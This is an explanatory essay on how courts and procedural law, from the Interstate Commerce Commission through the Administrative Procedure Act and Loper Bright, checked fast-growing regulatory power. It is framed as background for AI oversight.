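# How checks on government kept pace when regulatory power grew fast, and what that suggests for AI oversight

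## When government power grows quickly: the episodes and the question

Between the 1880s and the 1970s, the governments of the United States and Western Europe took on powers that few had previously held in peacetime. They set railway rates, supervised banks, fixed prices and rents, and ran pension and health schemes that reached nearly every household. Much of the growth came in bursts of a few years, during a depression or a war. Each burst raised the worry that officials with so much power over people's lives would become impossible to hold to account. Most of these countries still stayed free, and how they did so matters again now that governments are acquiring powers over artificial intelligence.

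The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the worry its most famous form in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), written in wartime Britain, where many people expected the government to plan the peace as it had planned the war. He argued that members of parliament can supervise officials well enough when they agree on a goal and leave only the details to others. But an economic plan requires somebody to settle whose wants come first (more milk for children, say, or better pay for farm workers), and no majority agrees on a full ranking. So members hand the choice to planners, and after that they can only accept or reject the plan as a whole. In the end, he wrote, "planning leads to dictatorship because dictatorship is the most effective instrument of coercion". He did not think this was inevitable, since people could turn back if they saw the danger in time, and he did not object to protecting citizens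 against severe hardship.

Governments did grow, roughly as much as Hayek feared. He suggested that once the authorities control more than half of national income, they indirectly control almost all economic life. In *Hayek's Slippery Slope, the Stability of the Mixed Economy*, Alves and Meadowcroft (2014) applied this threshold to ten Western countries. Average public spending in the ten rose from 18.6 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's yearly output) in 1920 to 49.5 per cent in 2010, when six were above half. In its 2011 ratings, Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries on freedom, gave all ten the best possible marks for political rights and civil liberties.

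Bruce Caldwell (2010), in *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State*, thinks this is the wrong test. Caldwell edits Hayek's collected works, so he is hardly neutral, but the historical context supports him. In 1942 the British Labour Party's conference had endorsed public ownership of the essential instruments of production, and that programme was Hayek's main target. No electorate ever voted for it in full, so the strict claim has never been tested directly in a democracy. The indirect evidence tends to support Hayek. Benzecry, Reinarts and Smith (2024), in *You have nothing to lose but your chains*, compared state ownership with political liberties in a large academic dataset on political systems. They found no lasting case of political freedom under a state-owned economy, only temporary ones in countries such as Belarus and Ukraine during their transitions.

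Both findings can be right. Postwar democracies left most firms in private hands and then taxed and regulated them heavily, which is not the full socialism Caldwell has in mind. The narrow reading doesn't fully defend Hayek, though, because, as Alves and Meadowcroft point out, he also objected to price controls, wage controls and output targets for private firms, and democracies have used all of these. American price control in the 1940s is therefore a closer test of his warning than the size of any welfare budget, though it was a short one.

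Hayek also argued that limits on power keep it from being arbitrary, and that elections alone do not supply those limits. This might help separate the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Berggren (2026) built a mathematical model around a similar idea in *When does a welfare state become a road to serfdom*. In the model, voters like officials who decide case by case, especially in a crisis, because such officials act fast and can target help precisely. Exceptions then accumulate. This drift toward arbitrary power can occur at any level of spending, and constitutional rules that require general laws and independent court review can stop it without capping the budget. Berggren derives this from assumptions about voters and politicians, so the model shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how often it has operated.

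### The terms

Restaurant hygiene illustrates the main terms. A legislature passes a law that lets a food agency protect diners. This grant of power to make binding rules or decisions is **delegation**. The agency orders every kitchen to keep raw meat below a certain temperature. Issuing a general rule like this is **rulemaking**. An inspector then finds one kitchen too warm, and the agency closes it for a week. Deciding an individual case is **adjudication**. The owner believes the thermometer was faulty and goes to court, where a judge examines the decision and can set it aside. This is **judicial review**. The agency's practical ability to write the rules, inspect the kitchens, decide the cases and enforce the results is its **regulatory state capacity**. An agency with broad legal powers but only three inspectors has very little capacity.

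A **check** is any person or body outside the regulator that can learn what it does and stop, reverse or punish it. The court in the example is a check. A newspaper meets at most the first part of the definition, since a reporter can find out about the faulty thermometer but needs a judge, a minister or voters to reopen the kitchen. **Lag** is the number of years between the grant of a power and the first working check on it. If the food agency gained its powers in 1950 and owners had nowhere to appeal until 1958, the lag was eight years. The best-known American lag lasted 13 years. Congress began creating the agencies of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's response to the Depression, in 1933, and passed the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on how agencies must act, in 1946.

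### A race between state and society

Why would checks on government grow when the people who hold power have reason to prevent them? *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) addresses this question with a model of a contest between the elite, who control the state, and society, meaning everyone else. Each side has a stock of capacity between 0 and 1. The elite's stock, *s*, is its ability to tax, administer and enforce. Society's stock, *x*, is its ability to organise and act together, through assemblies, parties, strikes or protests. Both stocks wear away at a constant rate δ, so each side must keep investing to maintain its capacity.

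From time to time the two sides clash and the winner takes the whole of the economy's income. The elite wins if

s ≥ x + σ

where σ is luck, a random number centred on zero, with small values likelier than large ones. The chance of winning therefore depends only on the gap between the two stocks, and this has a large effect on how much each side wants to invest. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a figure chosen here purely for illustration). If both sides stand at 0.5, the elite has an even chance, and another 0.1 of capacity lifts that chance to about 63 per cent. If the elite stands at 0.8 and society at 0.1, the elite already wins 99 times in 100, and the same extra 0.1 adds little more than half a percentage point. Society is just as discouraged, since its own extra 0.1 would raise its chance from about 1 per cent to about 2. Close rivals invest hard,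 and lopsided ones don't bother.

The other ingredient is a cost threshold, γ. Below the threshold every unit of new capacity costs extra, and the surcharge is larger the further below it a player has fallen. The reasoning is that starting is the expensive part. A state that has never collected an excise tax has to recruit, train, pay and station its collectors before the first coin arrives, and people who have never organised have to build associations before they can resist anything. Putting the two ingredients together gives the speed at which society's capacity changes, as long as society is investing at all:

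dx/dt = (c′)⁻¹[ h(x − s) − max(γ − x, 0) ] − δ

The term h(x − s) is the gain from a little more capacity, which is largest when the two sides have equal capacity. The max term is the extra cost of being below the threshold. The function (c′)⁻¹ converts the gain minus this extra cost into an amount of investment, and δ is the rate at which capacity wears away. The elite's equation is the same, except that s and x are swapped and the elite has its own costs and threshold.

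The system settles in one of three places, depending on where it starts. If the elite and society begin fairly level, each keeps investing to match the other until both reach full capacity, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call an inclusive state. If the elite begins far ahead, society's capacity falls to zero and the result is a despotic state. If society begins far ahead, the state's capacity declines and the result is a weak state. The paper's most surprising result is that the despotic state ends up less capable than the inclusive one. Rulers with no rival stop building capacity when the benefit of adding a little more no longer exceeds the effort of maintaining it.

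In their 2019 book, the two call the middle region the narrow corridor, where state and society are evenly enough matched that both grow stronger. They call the race between state and society inside it the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in place. In the getAbstract interview *The Emergence of Liberty Is Perhaps Even More Surprising than Economic Growth*, Acemoglu applied this idea to Hayek. He said liberty survived the stronger state because society became "more active and more vigilant" in response.

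In the paper, all three outcomes are possible when the players are short-sighted, or far-sighted but impatient. If both sides care enough about the distant future, the despotic and weak outcomes disappear and every starting point leads to the inclusive state. The danger therefore depends partly on the gap and partly on how far ahead people look, and a crisis worsens both.

### Why the same war built one country and ruined another's freedom

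A war that forces every government to raise its capacity by the same amount can have different effects, depending on how strong each state already was relative to society. A weak state may become strong enough to compete with society, so that both build strength in response to each other. If the two were already evenly matched, the elite can gain so much power that society stops competing. Where the state was almost absent, the increase may change nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate all three outcomes with European cases.

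In 1291 the Swiss cantons of Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden swore to come to one another's aid and to accept no judge from outside their valleys. The Habsburg dukes, their nominal overlords, kept trying to reassert control by force, and the threat drove otherwise stubborn cantons into a confederation. Their assemblies survived, so local people became better organised as the state did. Montenegro's clans also fought the Ottomans continually, which made them cooperate a little more, but they would not accept a central government. When their prince tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860.

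In Prussia, by contrast, the ruler gained power without a check on how he used it. Rulers of Brandenburg-Prussia had to negotiate taxes with the Estates, representative assemblies in which the nobility had its own chamber. The Thirty Years War had devastated the country, and the Elector, Frederick William, wanted an army. In 1653 the Estates of Brandenburg granted him 530,000 thalers over six years and let him collect the money himself rather than leaving that to their own people. He used this right to start building a bureaucracy, and before long he was taxing without consent. In 1655 he set up a war commissary that combined tax collection with military organisation. By 1659 he had arrested or intimidated the Estates' leading members, and the Estates had retreated to local business.

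The Prussian story also shows why lag matters. After a sudden rise in the state's capacity, the gap is widest before anybody has responded. In the model, if the gap is too wide, society cuts its investment instead of raising it. A check that might have worked in the second year may therefore fail in the tenth because nobody is left to use it.

The historical cases fit Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but this is weak support because they place each country in its region partly by looking at what happened to it afterwards, and they have no separate measure of where the boundaries lay in 1600. Their evidence that inclusive states grow more capable is also thin. They put Swiss taxes at about 10 per cent of national income in 1860, compared with 5 per cent in Prussia, but the recorded Swiss figure is 1.8 per cent and covers only central government. The rest is an estimate that relies on how much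 larger cantonal taxes were than federal ones a century later.

A bigger gap for anyone who wants to build a check is that the model predicts competition between state and society without naming the institutions that carry it out. It treats society as a single player with a single number, so a court, a trade union and a riot all count as the same thing. Catalyst's *Book Review* of *The Narrow Corridor* criticizes the book for never properly defining society. The economist Deirdre McCloskey, in *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, finds the model mechanical and says it confuses necessary conditions with sufficient ones. Acemoglu would defend the omission. In MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, he denies that liberty originates in "clever institutional design" and credits people who mobilise to defend it.

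That is a real challenge to the idea that courts and procedures protect anyone, since they may simply be a product of a mobilised society. But mobilised people still need someone who can find out what an agency did and someone with the authority to reverse it. Finding out which bodies did this, and how soon after the power grew, requires looking at particular countries and dates.

### The episodes and how much government grew

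Tanzi and Schuknecht (1996), writing for the International Monetary Fund, date the end of the minimal state to about 1937 and find that enthusiasm for public spending was greatest from 1960 to 1980. Their later long-run figures appear in Econlib's *Government Growth*. American employment records follow the New Deal and the Second World War more closely. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Full-time equivalent employees* covers federal work relief, which gave public jobs to the unemployed. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Executive Branch Civilian Employment Since 1940* covers the wartime agencies.

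| Episode | Measure | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Progressive Era, 1887 to 1916 | Government spending, % of GDP | 7.3 (about 1870) | 7.5 (1913) | Econlib |
| New Deal, 1933 to 1940 | Federal work-relief employees | 373,000 (1933) | 2.33 million (1936) | FRED |
| US wartime price control, 1942 to 1947 | Staff of federal civilian agencies | 443,000 (1940) | 735,000 (1943) | OPM |
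| Postwar West Germany | Government spending, % of GDP | 32.4 (1960) | 47.9 (1980) | Econlib |
| Postwar France | Government spending, % of GDP | 34.6 (1960) | 46.1 (1980) | Econlib |
| Postwar Britain | Government spending, % of GDP | 32.2 (1960) | 43.0 (1980) | Econlib |
| Postwar Scandinavia (Sweden) | Government spending, % of GDP | 31.0 (1960) | 60.1 (1980) | Econlib |

None of these numbers directly measures the state's capacity to regulate, and the first row shows this most clearly. American government spending hardly changed in the Progressive Era, when Congress set up its first national regulators. A commission that regulates railway rates costs the Treasury almost nothing but can still shift large sums of money.

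The New Deal row errs the other way, because it counts people on relief jobs, hardly any of whom regulated anybody. It does show how quickly the numbers rose and that the rise was temporary, since the same series falls to 47,000 by 1943. In *Functions of Government Workers*, Fabricant (1949) judged the New Deal a substantial cause, though not the only one, of the faster growth in government employment after 1933. The wartime row is also a stand-in, because the personnel office's table has no separate line for the Office of Price Administration, which ran the controls. Of the 292,000 extra staff, 230,000 fall under "Other", where a temporary wartime agency would presumably be counted.

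Government spending probably overstates how much control postwar European states had over their economies. Much of the money was paid out as pensions and benefits, and recipients, not planners, decided how to spend it. Bergh (2020), in *Hayekian welfare states*, uses this kind of distinction to explain how economic freedom can coexist with big government, since a public sector can spend heavily without requiring officials to know and direct everything.

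### What the survivors cannot show

Every country in the table was a democracy in 1980 and is one now, which is a serious weakness. Even if all of them turn out to have had courts that could overturn a regulator's decision, a table of only countries that are still democracies can't show whether the courts kept them free, or whether free countries tend to have such courts and something else kept them free.

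Total spending doesn't help separate them either. Alves and Meadowcroft note that the long-run growth of government looks much the same in Germany, Italy and Spain, which all had dictatorships, as in countries that never did. In 1937 the state spent 31.1 per cent of GDP in Mussolini's Italy and 30.0 per cent in Britain.

They also offer an explanation of postwar stability that doesn't involve checks. When government is small, the first groups to lobby for a subsidy or a protective rule gain a lot with little effort, so government grows. As it grows, the easy gains run out and further lobbying is no longer worthwhile, so growth levels off well short of total control. If this explanation is complete, the postwar democracies would have stayed free even with poor courts and no complaint bodies, and copying their institutions would achieve little.

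Finding out requires looking at the failures too. The Weimar Republic had courts, a constitution and a professional civil service, yet in 1933 its parliament gave Hitler's cabinet general lawmaking power, so no check that Weimar had can be enough by itself. Free countries have had smaller failures, in agencies that operated for decades before any outsider could stop them. These are in some ways the more useful comparison, because the agencies share a country, voters and a constitution, and differ mainly in how long they went without an outside check.

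## Courts that review regulators without replacing them

Some American agencies operated for decades before any outsider could stop them, but courts could block the country's first major national regulator from the start. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to stop railroads from charging unreasonable rates and from favouring some customers and towns over others. Its five members could investigate a rate and order a change, but the order had no force until the commission won an injunction, a judge's command to obey, from a federal court. The courts used their power over these orders so freely that for almost twenty years the commission could barely regulate.

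The trouble came from how judges understood their job. Merrill (2011) explains in *Article III, Agency Adjudication, and the Origins of the Appellate Review Model* that nineteenth-century federal courts either declined to review an official's decision or decided the whole case from scratch. Nobody had worked out how a court and an agency might share a decision. An injunction case was a fresh trial, so a railroad could save its best evidence for the judge. The average case took four years to reach a final judgment.

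In 1897 the Supreme Court weakened the commission further. In the Maximum Rate Case, the Court held that the commission could condemn an existing rate but could not set a future one. In the Alabama Midland case, it confirmed that courts could take new evidence and judge the facts. Justice John Marshall Harlan complained in dissent that such rulings went far to make the commission "a useless body for all practical purposes". According to *The Interstate Commerce Act*, a short history from the University of Groningen, the railroads won 15 of 16 Supreme Court cases over the commission's rate rulings. The commission had also weakened itself in its first years by granting the railroads many exemptions and doing little about discrimination.

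### How the Supreme Court backed down

Small shippers in the West and South were furious, and President Theodore Roosevelt took up their cause. Gordon explains in *Hepburn Act 34 Stat. 584 (1906)* that the act, passed in June 1906, let the commission set maximum rates once it had condemned the existing ones in a hearing. Merrill thinks historians have overlooked another important change, which was that the commission's orders now took effect on their own after at least thirty days. A railroad that objected had to go to court first and persuade a judge to stop the order. If it ignored an order that had taken effect, it could be fined $5,000 for each offence.

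All this would have achieved little if judges had gone on retrying every case, and the Senate argued for nearly four months about how far courts should review rates. One camp wanted courts to step in only when a rate was so low that it confiscated the railroad's property, which the Constitution forbids. The other wanted to let judges strike down any rate they thought unreasonable. One senator objected that judges would then try cases "as if no such body as the Interstate Commerce Commission had ever existed". The Senate finally passed an act that left the question open.

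By 1912 the Supreme Court had settled how closely courts should review the Interstate Commerce Commission's decisions. In *ICC v. Illinois Central* (1910) the justices said they would ask whether the commission had violated the Constitution, exceeded the powers Congress gave it, or used those powers so unreasonably that it had in effect exceeded them. They would not overturn a lawful order merely because they thought it unwise. In *ICC v. Union Pacific* (1912) they added that on factual matters they would look only for "substantial evidence", meaning more than a scintilla. Appeal judges already treated jury verdicts in much the same way, leaving a verdict alone if reasonable jurors could have reached it on the evidence they heard, even if the judges disagreed with it. The Court also told lower courts to rely on the commission's own record where possible, which discouraged railroads from withholding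 evidence from the commission.

Merrill believes the justices retreated because they feared that Congress would do something more drastic to the courts. He infers this from the timing, but the inference is a good one, since the Hepburn Act did not require the new approach and no scholar had proposed it. Later events also fit his explanation. In 1910 Congress set up a specialist Commerce Court for railroad cases, and its judges went back to substituting their own judgment for the commission's. The Supreme Court overturned four of the first five Commerce Court decisions it reviewed, and Congress abolished the new court in 1913.

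The episode partly supports Acemoglu's claim that liberty depends more on mobilised people than on clever design. Organised shippers and farmers forced the change, but the rule the judges devised under that pressure was a piece of institutional design, and it lasted long after the farmers had lost much of their influence. From 1936 to 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the commission in about 93 per cent of cases, according to Huntington's *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952), which also argues that the commission had by then come to depend on the railroads for political support. Because courts hear only from people who sue, a regulator's high success rate in court may mean that it is careful, or that the companies it regulates are content.

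### Crowell, Morgan and an imaginary wheat shipment

Charles Evans Hughes, Chief Justice from 1930 to 1941, extended the railroad compromise to regulators in general. In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), a federal official had ordered an employer to compensate an injured maritime worker, and the employer argued that the man did not work for him. Courts had traditionally decided disputes between two private parties. Hughes let officials decide them, on conditions that Vermeule's *Portrait of an Equilibrium* describes as a treaty of peace between the administrative state and the rule of law.

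Under these conditions, courts would decide questions of law for themselves. The official would decide ordinary facts, such as how badly the worker was hurt, and a judge would accept those findings if substantial evidence in a written record supported them. A court would, however, find for itself the facts on which the official's authority depended, such as whether the injury happened on navigable water and whether the man was an employee, and the facts on which a constitutional right depended. The reason for these exceptions is that an official who makes the final decision on the facts that give him power can extend that power by getting them wrong.

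*Morgan v. United States* (1936) dealt with how an agency must reach a decision. The Secretary of Agriculture had cut the fees that livestock agents could charge at the Kansas City stockyards, and the agents alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence. Hughes ruled that "the one who decides must hear". Assistants could collect and sift the evidence, but the person deciding had to consider it.

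Suppose that in 1937 a Nebraska farmers' cooperative complains that a railroad charges 20 cents to carry a hundred pounds of wheat to Omaha. At the hearing the railroad's accountant puts the cost at 17 cents, and the cooperative's expert puts it at 12. The commissioners study the record, set a maximum of 15 cents and explain why. The railroad sues before the order takes effect.

If the railroad argues that the commissioners should have believed its accountant, it will lose, even if the judge would have chosen 16 cents himself. If it argues that the statute does not allow the commission to consider how poor the farmers are, the judge interprets the statute himself. If it argues that a federal commission has no authority over the wheat because it never leaves Nebraska, the judge can take evidence on where the trains go. He would also decide for himself whether 15 cents is low enough to confiscate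 the railroad's property. If the commissioners signed the order without considering the evidence, the order is invalid, however sensible the rate. When any of these challenges succeeds, the judge blocks the order but does not set a new rate. The commission can then decide again if it has authority over the shipment.

Sharing the work this way also makes the volume of cases manageable. Fallon (2024) cites a 2019 tally of fewer than 900 federal judgeships with life tenure, compared with more than 1,900 administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies, and over 10,000 other agency officials who conduct hearings. Federal judges could retry only a small fraction of the cases these officials decide.

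### The fight of 1935 to 1937

Besides reviewing particular orders, courts can decide how much power Congress may hand to regulators. The Supreme Court did so in two cases about the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, one of the main laws of the New Deal. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan* (January 1935), it struck down the president's power to ban shipments of "hot oil", which was oil pumped in excess of state quotas, because Congress had not said when he should use that power. During the case, it also emerged that officials had accidentally deleted the clause of the oil code they were enforcing, and that nobody had noticed for about a year.

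*Schechter Poultry v. United States* (May 1935) went further. The act let the president approve codes of "fair competition" for whole industries, often drafted by trade associations. The government prosecuted the Schechter brothers, Brooklyn poultry dealers, for breaking the poultry code, including by selling an unfit chicken. The justices ruled unanimously that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power with almost no limits and had exceeded its power over interstate commerce. Even Benjamin Cardozo, the only dissenter in the oil case, called this "delegation running riot". The act was already due to expire in less than three weeks. On the same day, in *Humphrey's Executor*, the Court limited the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

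After more defeats in 1936 and a landslide re-election, Roosevelt tried to change the Court itself. In February 1937 he proposed adding a justice for every one over seventy who did not retire, up to six. He said the elderly judges were falling behind with their work. Hughes answered in a letter to a senator that the Court was up to date. Then, in March and April, the Court upheld a state minimum wage and the National Labor Relations Act, which protected unions. Justice Owen Roberts had voted privately for the minimum wage in December 1936, before Roosevelt announced the plan that people have long credited with scaring him into changing sides. He may still have been reacting to the election. In July the Senate, where Roosevelt's party held more than three quarters of the seats, voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, and it died there.

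The bill failed, but Roosevelt got most of what he had wanted from it. The Court stopped blocking his main programmes, and by the summer of 1941 he had appointed seven of its nine justices through ordinary vacancies. Vermeule notes that judges also stopped trying to limit how much power Congress could delegate. In *Yakus* (1944) they upheld the delegation behind wartime price control. The Court kept its nine seats and its authority to review what regulators did. Judges could not have protected its independence on their own, and it survived because senators who supported the New Deal still refused to let a president remake the Court.

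### Did a day in commission replace the day in court?

In the 1830s Alexis de Tocqueville predicted that a national administration in America would bring "insufferable despotism". Ernst (2014), in *Tocqueville's Nightmare*, argues that lawyers and judges prevented this by changing what the rule of law meant. The Oxford law professor A. V. Dicey had held that ordinary courts must be able to find the facts and apply the law to any official act. Rosenblum, in *Administration and Legal Orthodoxy*, sums up how Charles Evans Hughes adapted this view. Dicey wanted courts to have the last word because he trusted them to protect people's rights, so there was less need for a court to decide a case again if a commission had protected those rights adequately and given the person what Ernst calls a "day in commission" that was fair.

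According to Ernst, some of the country's best corporate lawyers, who might have fought the commissions, helped build them. They did so partly because they preferred trained commissioners to corrupt legislatures, and partly because court-like hearings kept their own skills valuable. In 1946 Congress wrote much of the compromise into the Administrative Procedure Act.

Vermeule accepts that this balance existed but argues that it later dissolved, mostly because judges gave their authority away. In 1944 the Supreme Court began to accept agencies' views on some legal questions. In *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) it made this a general rule, known as Chevron deference. If a statute was unclear, judges had to accept any reasonable reading by the agency, even if they preferred another. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013) the Court applied the same rule to the limits of an agency's own authority, which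 Crowell had kept for judges. Agencies had also moved from deciding cases to writing general rules, especially in the 1970s, and Crowell barely covered those. Courts developed "hard look" review, which tests whether an agency reasoned properly, though the Supreme Court sometimes restrained them.

Vermeule is right about the formal rules, but *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) gives reason to doubt that the change mattered as much in practice. Stiglitz used language models, tuned on examples that legal experts had labelled, to analyse about 500,000 published federal cases since 1875. Agencies did not consistently win more often when the rules became more deferential, either after 1937 or after Chevron.

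An obvious objection is that agencies may respond to lenient judges by taking more liberties with the law, so that they lose as often as before. Stiglitz tests this with a small model. An agency chooses how bold a reading of the statute to adopt, *x*, from 0 to 1. Each judge tolerates boldness up to some personal limit, and deference raises every limit by δ. The agency gains *x* if it wins and nothing if it loses. If the judges' limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected gain is

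x(1 − x + δ)

which is greatest at x = (1 + δ)/2. With no deference the agency picks 0.5 and wins half its cases. If δ is 0.2 (an arbitrary figure), it picks 0.6 and wins 60 per cent. It would have won 70 per cent had it stayed at 0.5, so it uses half the benefit to be bolder and half to win more often. Stiglitz shows that this kind of split is typical, which means that a real increase in deference should still show up in the results, though at a reduced size.

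Stiglitz suspects that judges have too little time to examine most cases from scratch, so they lean towards the agency whatever the official rule. When they care about a case, the rules are flexible enough to let them reach the result they want. His data can't show whether he is right, because the judges changed along with the rules. Roosevelt's appointees arrived after 1937, and Ronald Reagan's were arriving around the time of Chevron. Win rates are also a poor measure of how bold the agencies became, which is a large part of Vermeule's complaint.

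Ernst's argument seems to hold better for agencies' findings of fact than for their readings of law, since courts still generally accept those findings when substantial evidence supports them. Even on facts, though, the old agreement has weakened. *Congressional Power, Public Rights, and Non-Article III Adjudication* (Golden and Lee, 2023) says the consensus behind letting agencies decide cases, subject to appeal, "has collapsed". In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) the Supreme Court held that when the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, seeks a fine for fraud, the accused has a right to a jury, so a hearing before the commission is no longer enough in those cases.

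### Loper Bright and after

Within ten years of Ernst's book, the Supreme Court largely restored a world in which judges decide every legal question for themselves, which Vermeule had called "now unimaginable". The case, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (June 2024), began with a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers who monitored their catch. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that under the Administrative Procedure Act judges must use their independent judgment about what a statute means. The Court overruled Chevron but let earlier rulings that relied on it stand.

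The decision left agencies some room. A judge may find that the best reading of a statute gives the agency a choice, for instance by letting it define a term. The court then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and acted reasonably. Judges may also give weight to an agency's view if it is well reasoned and consistent.

| Question | Crowell (1932) | Chevron (1984 to 2024) | Loper Bright (2024) |
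|---|---|---|---|
| What the law means | Court decides | Court accepts a reasonable agency reading of an unclear law | Court decides, unless Congress left the choice to the agency |
| Ordinary facts | Agency decides, with substantial evidence | Same | Same |
| Facts on which the agency's authority depends | Court decides afresh | Courts rarely apply the Crowell rule | No change |

*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after *Loper Bright*. Judges accepted the agency's reading of the law in 52 of them, or 57 per cent. Earlier studies of Chevron cases had put the figure above 70 per cent. Goodwin and Holm work at the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours strong regulation. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), written in support of *Loper Bright*, presents the same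 fall as a sign that the ruling is working. A Justice Department tax lawyer quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami* saw no "massive unwinding" of regulation and thought agencies' win rates had stayed fairly consistent.

The fall in the agencies' win rate is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With 91 cases, chance alone could move the rate by about ten percentage points either way, and the mix of cases may differ from that in the older studies. Agencies also wrote many of these rules when they still expected deference. If Stiglitz's model is right, they will now choose safer readings of statutes and their win rate should partly recover. Loper Bright would still have had an effect, because the agencies would be attempting less.

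Some of the agencies' losses in court have been substantial. Unwritten Law's *How Loper Bright Is Changing the Courts* (2026), by lawyers who favour the Loper Bright ruling, describes one in which a federal appeals court struck down a Federal Communications Commission rule against "digital discrimination" in broadband access because the agency had exceeded its authority. One argument for ending Chevron also looks weaker than it did. Justice Neil Gorsuch had complained that deference let agencies reverse themselves with every change of government. But Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, whose research is reported in Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, found that agencies rarely reversed the legal interpretations in regulations that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had upheld under Chevron between 2004 and 2024.

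Agencies' win rate also varied widely with how judges read the statute. Agencies won only 4 of the 19 cases in which judges thought the statute was clear, but 16 of the 18 in which judges decided that Congress had left the matter to the agency's discretion. The sample is small, but the gap is large enough to matter when drafting laws. A legislature that wants a regulator to have discretion can no longer rely on courts to find it in vague wording, and has to grant it in the statute itself.

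## The Administrative Procedure Act and the thirteen years it took

The Administrative Procedure Act, the statute behind the *Loper Bright* ruling, governs how almost every American federal agency makes rules and decides cases, and when courts can overturn those rules and decisions. President Harry Truman signed it in June 1946. It passed Congress with no recorded votes against it, although a 1940 fight over the same issue had split Congress and ended in a veto.

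The New Deal agencies faced some checks during the thirteen years before the Act. Judges issued more than 1,600 injunctions against New Deal laws within two years of Roosevelt's inauguration, according to *The Political Origins of the Administrative Procedure Act* (McNollgast, 1999). But many of the new statutes limited court review and contained few rules of procedure, so how fairly people were treated depended largely on the agency. Harry Hopkins, who ran federal relief, wouldn't tell even Congress how he allocated the money.

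### The bar association's campaign

In May 1933, two months after Roosevelt took office, the American Bar Association set up a committee on administrative law. Its members objected that a single agency could write a rule, prosecute somebody for breaking it and then judge the case. They also complained that people often got no proper hearing and could not challenge many agency decisions in court. Their early reports were fairly mild. In 1934 they accepted that Congress had to delegate some lawmaking to expert agencies, and their main proposal in those years was a special court for cases against the government.

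The argument became much angrier as dictators gained ground in Europe. Kovacs, in *Avoiding Authoritarianism in the Administrative Procedure Act* (2021), reports a 1936 poll in which 45 per cent of respondents believed that Roosevelt's policies could lead to a dictatorship. He won a landslide that autumn, so the fear evidently didn't decide the election. In 1937 he tried to enlarge the Supreme Court and to tighten his hold on the agencies through the Brownlow Committee's proposals, which alarmed even some Democrats. The following spring he published a letter saying he had neither the inclination nor the qualifications to be a dictator, but it did not ease the fears.

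By 1938 Roscoe Pound, a former dean of Harvard Law School, was chairing the bar association's committee. In his report, he accused the New Deal of "administrative absolutism", meaning a centralised administration that answered only to the president, made its own rules and escaped court review. He listed ten bad tendencies of officials, such as deciding a case after hearing only one side, or relying on inspectors' secret reports. He also compared the agencies with those of fascist and Soviet regimes, which Ernst calls "a highbrow form of red-baiting".

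The underlying complaint was still fair. Rabkin's *The Origins of the APA* (2021) quotes James Landis, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, writing admiringly in 1938 of an official who, Landis believed, had never read the statutes he enforced "more than casually".

### The Walter-Logan bill and Roosevelt's veto

The committee's proposals became the Walter-Logan bill, which Republicans and conservative Democrats pushed through Congress in 1940. The bill would have let anyone with a substantial interest in a rule less than three years old make the agency reconsider it at a public hearing. Opponents of a new rule could have challenged it at once in the federal appeals court in Washington.

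The bill exempted many agencies, most of them older than the New Deal. McNollgast think its sponsors wanted to spare agencies that Republican administrations had created. That explanation does not fit perfectly, because the exempt agencies included the Interstate Commerce Commission, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission, all created by laws that Democratic presidents signed, as well as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which dates from 1933.

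Each side accused the other of fascism. A Texas congressman said that an agency that could make, interpret and enforce its own rules had the same kind of power as Hitler and Mussolini. An opponent replied that the bill would hand the country to a "judicial fascisti". In November, while German bombers were attacking London, the Senate passed the bill by 27 votes to 25.

Roosevelt vetoed the bill on 18 December 1940. He argued in *Veto of a Bill Regulating Administrative Agencies* (1940) that courts are good at investigating single disputes but cannot handle thousands of them. The Interstate Commerce Commission existed, he said, because a shipper overcharged by a few dollars couldn't take on a railroad in court. He blamed the bill on lawyers who missed the rituals of the courtroom and on companies that wanted to escape regulation. He also feared that it would delay urgent defence work, such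 as the Treasury's control of foreign funds. He wanted to wait for a committee, which his Attorney General had appointed in 1939, to finish studying the agencies. The House voted 153 to 127 to override the veto, short of the two thirds needed.

### From the 1941 report to the 1946 Act

Dean Acheson chaired the Attorney General's committee, and its staff wrote 27 studies of how individual agencies worked. In the final report, in January 1941, all eleven members agreed that officials who investigate and prosecute a case should not also judge it, but they split seven to four on how much else to require. The majority wanted modest legislation and no new procedure for making rules. Three of the other four drafted a stricter code with advance notice of proposed rules, tight limits on private contact between hearing officers and other staff, and a list of grounds on which courts could reverse an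 agency.

Rabkin is unimpressed by the studies. The staff mostly asked agencies how they operated and wrote down the answers. They collected almost no figures on, for instance, how often courts upheld agency decisions. But the studies did calm the argument. Kovacs went through nearly 1,700 pages of Senate hearings and reports from the spring of 1941 and found that, outside the bar association's contributions, they barely mention dictatorship or totalitarianism.

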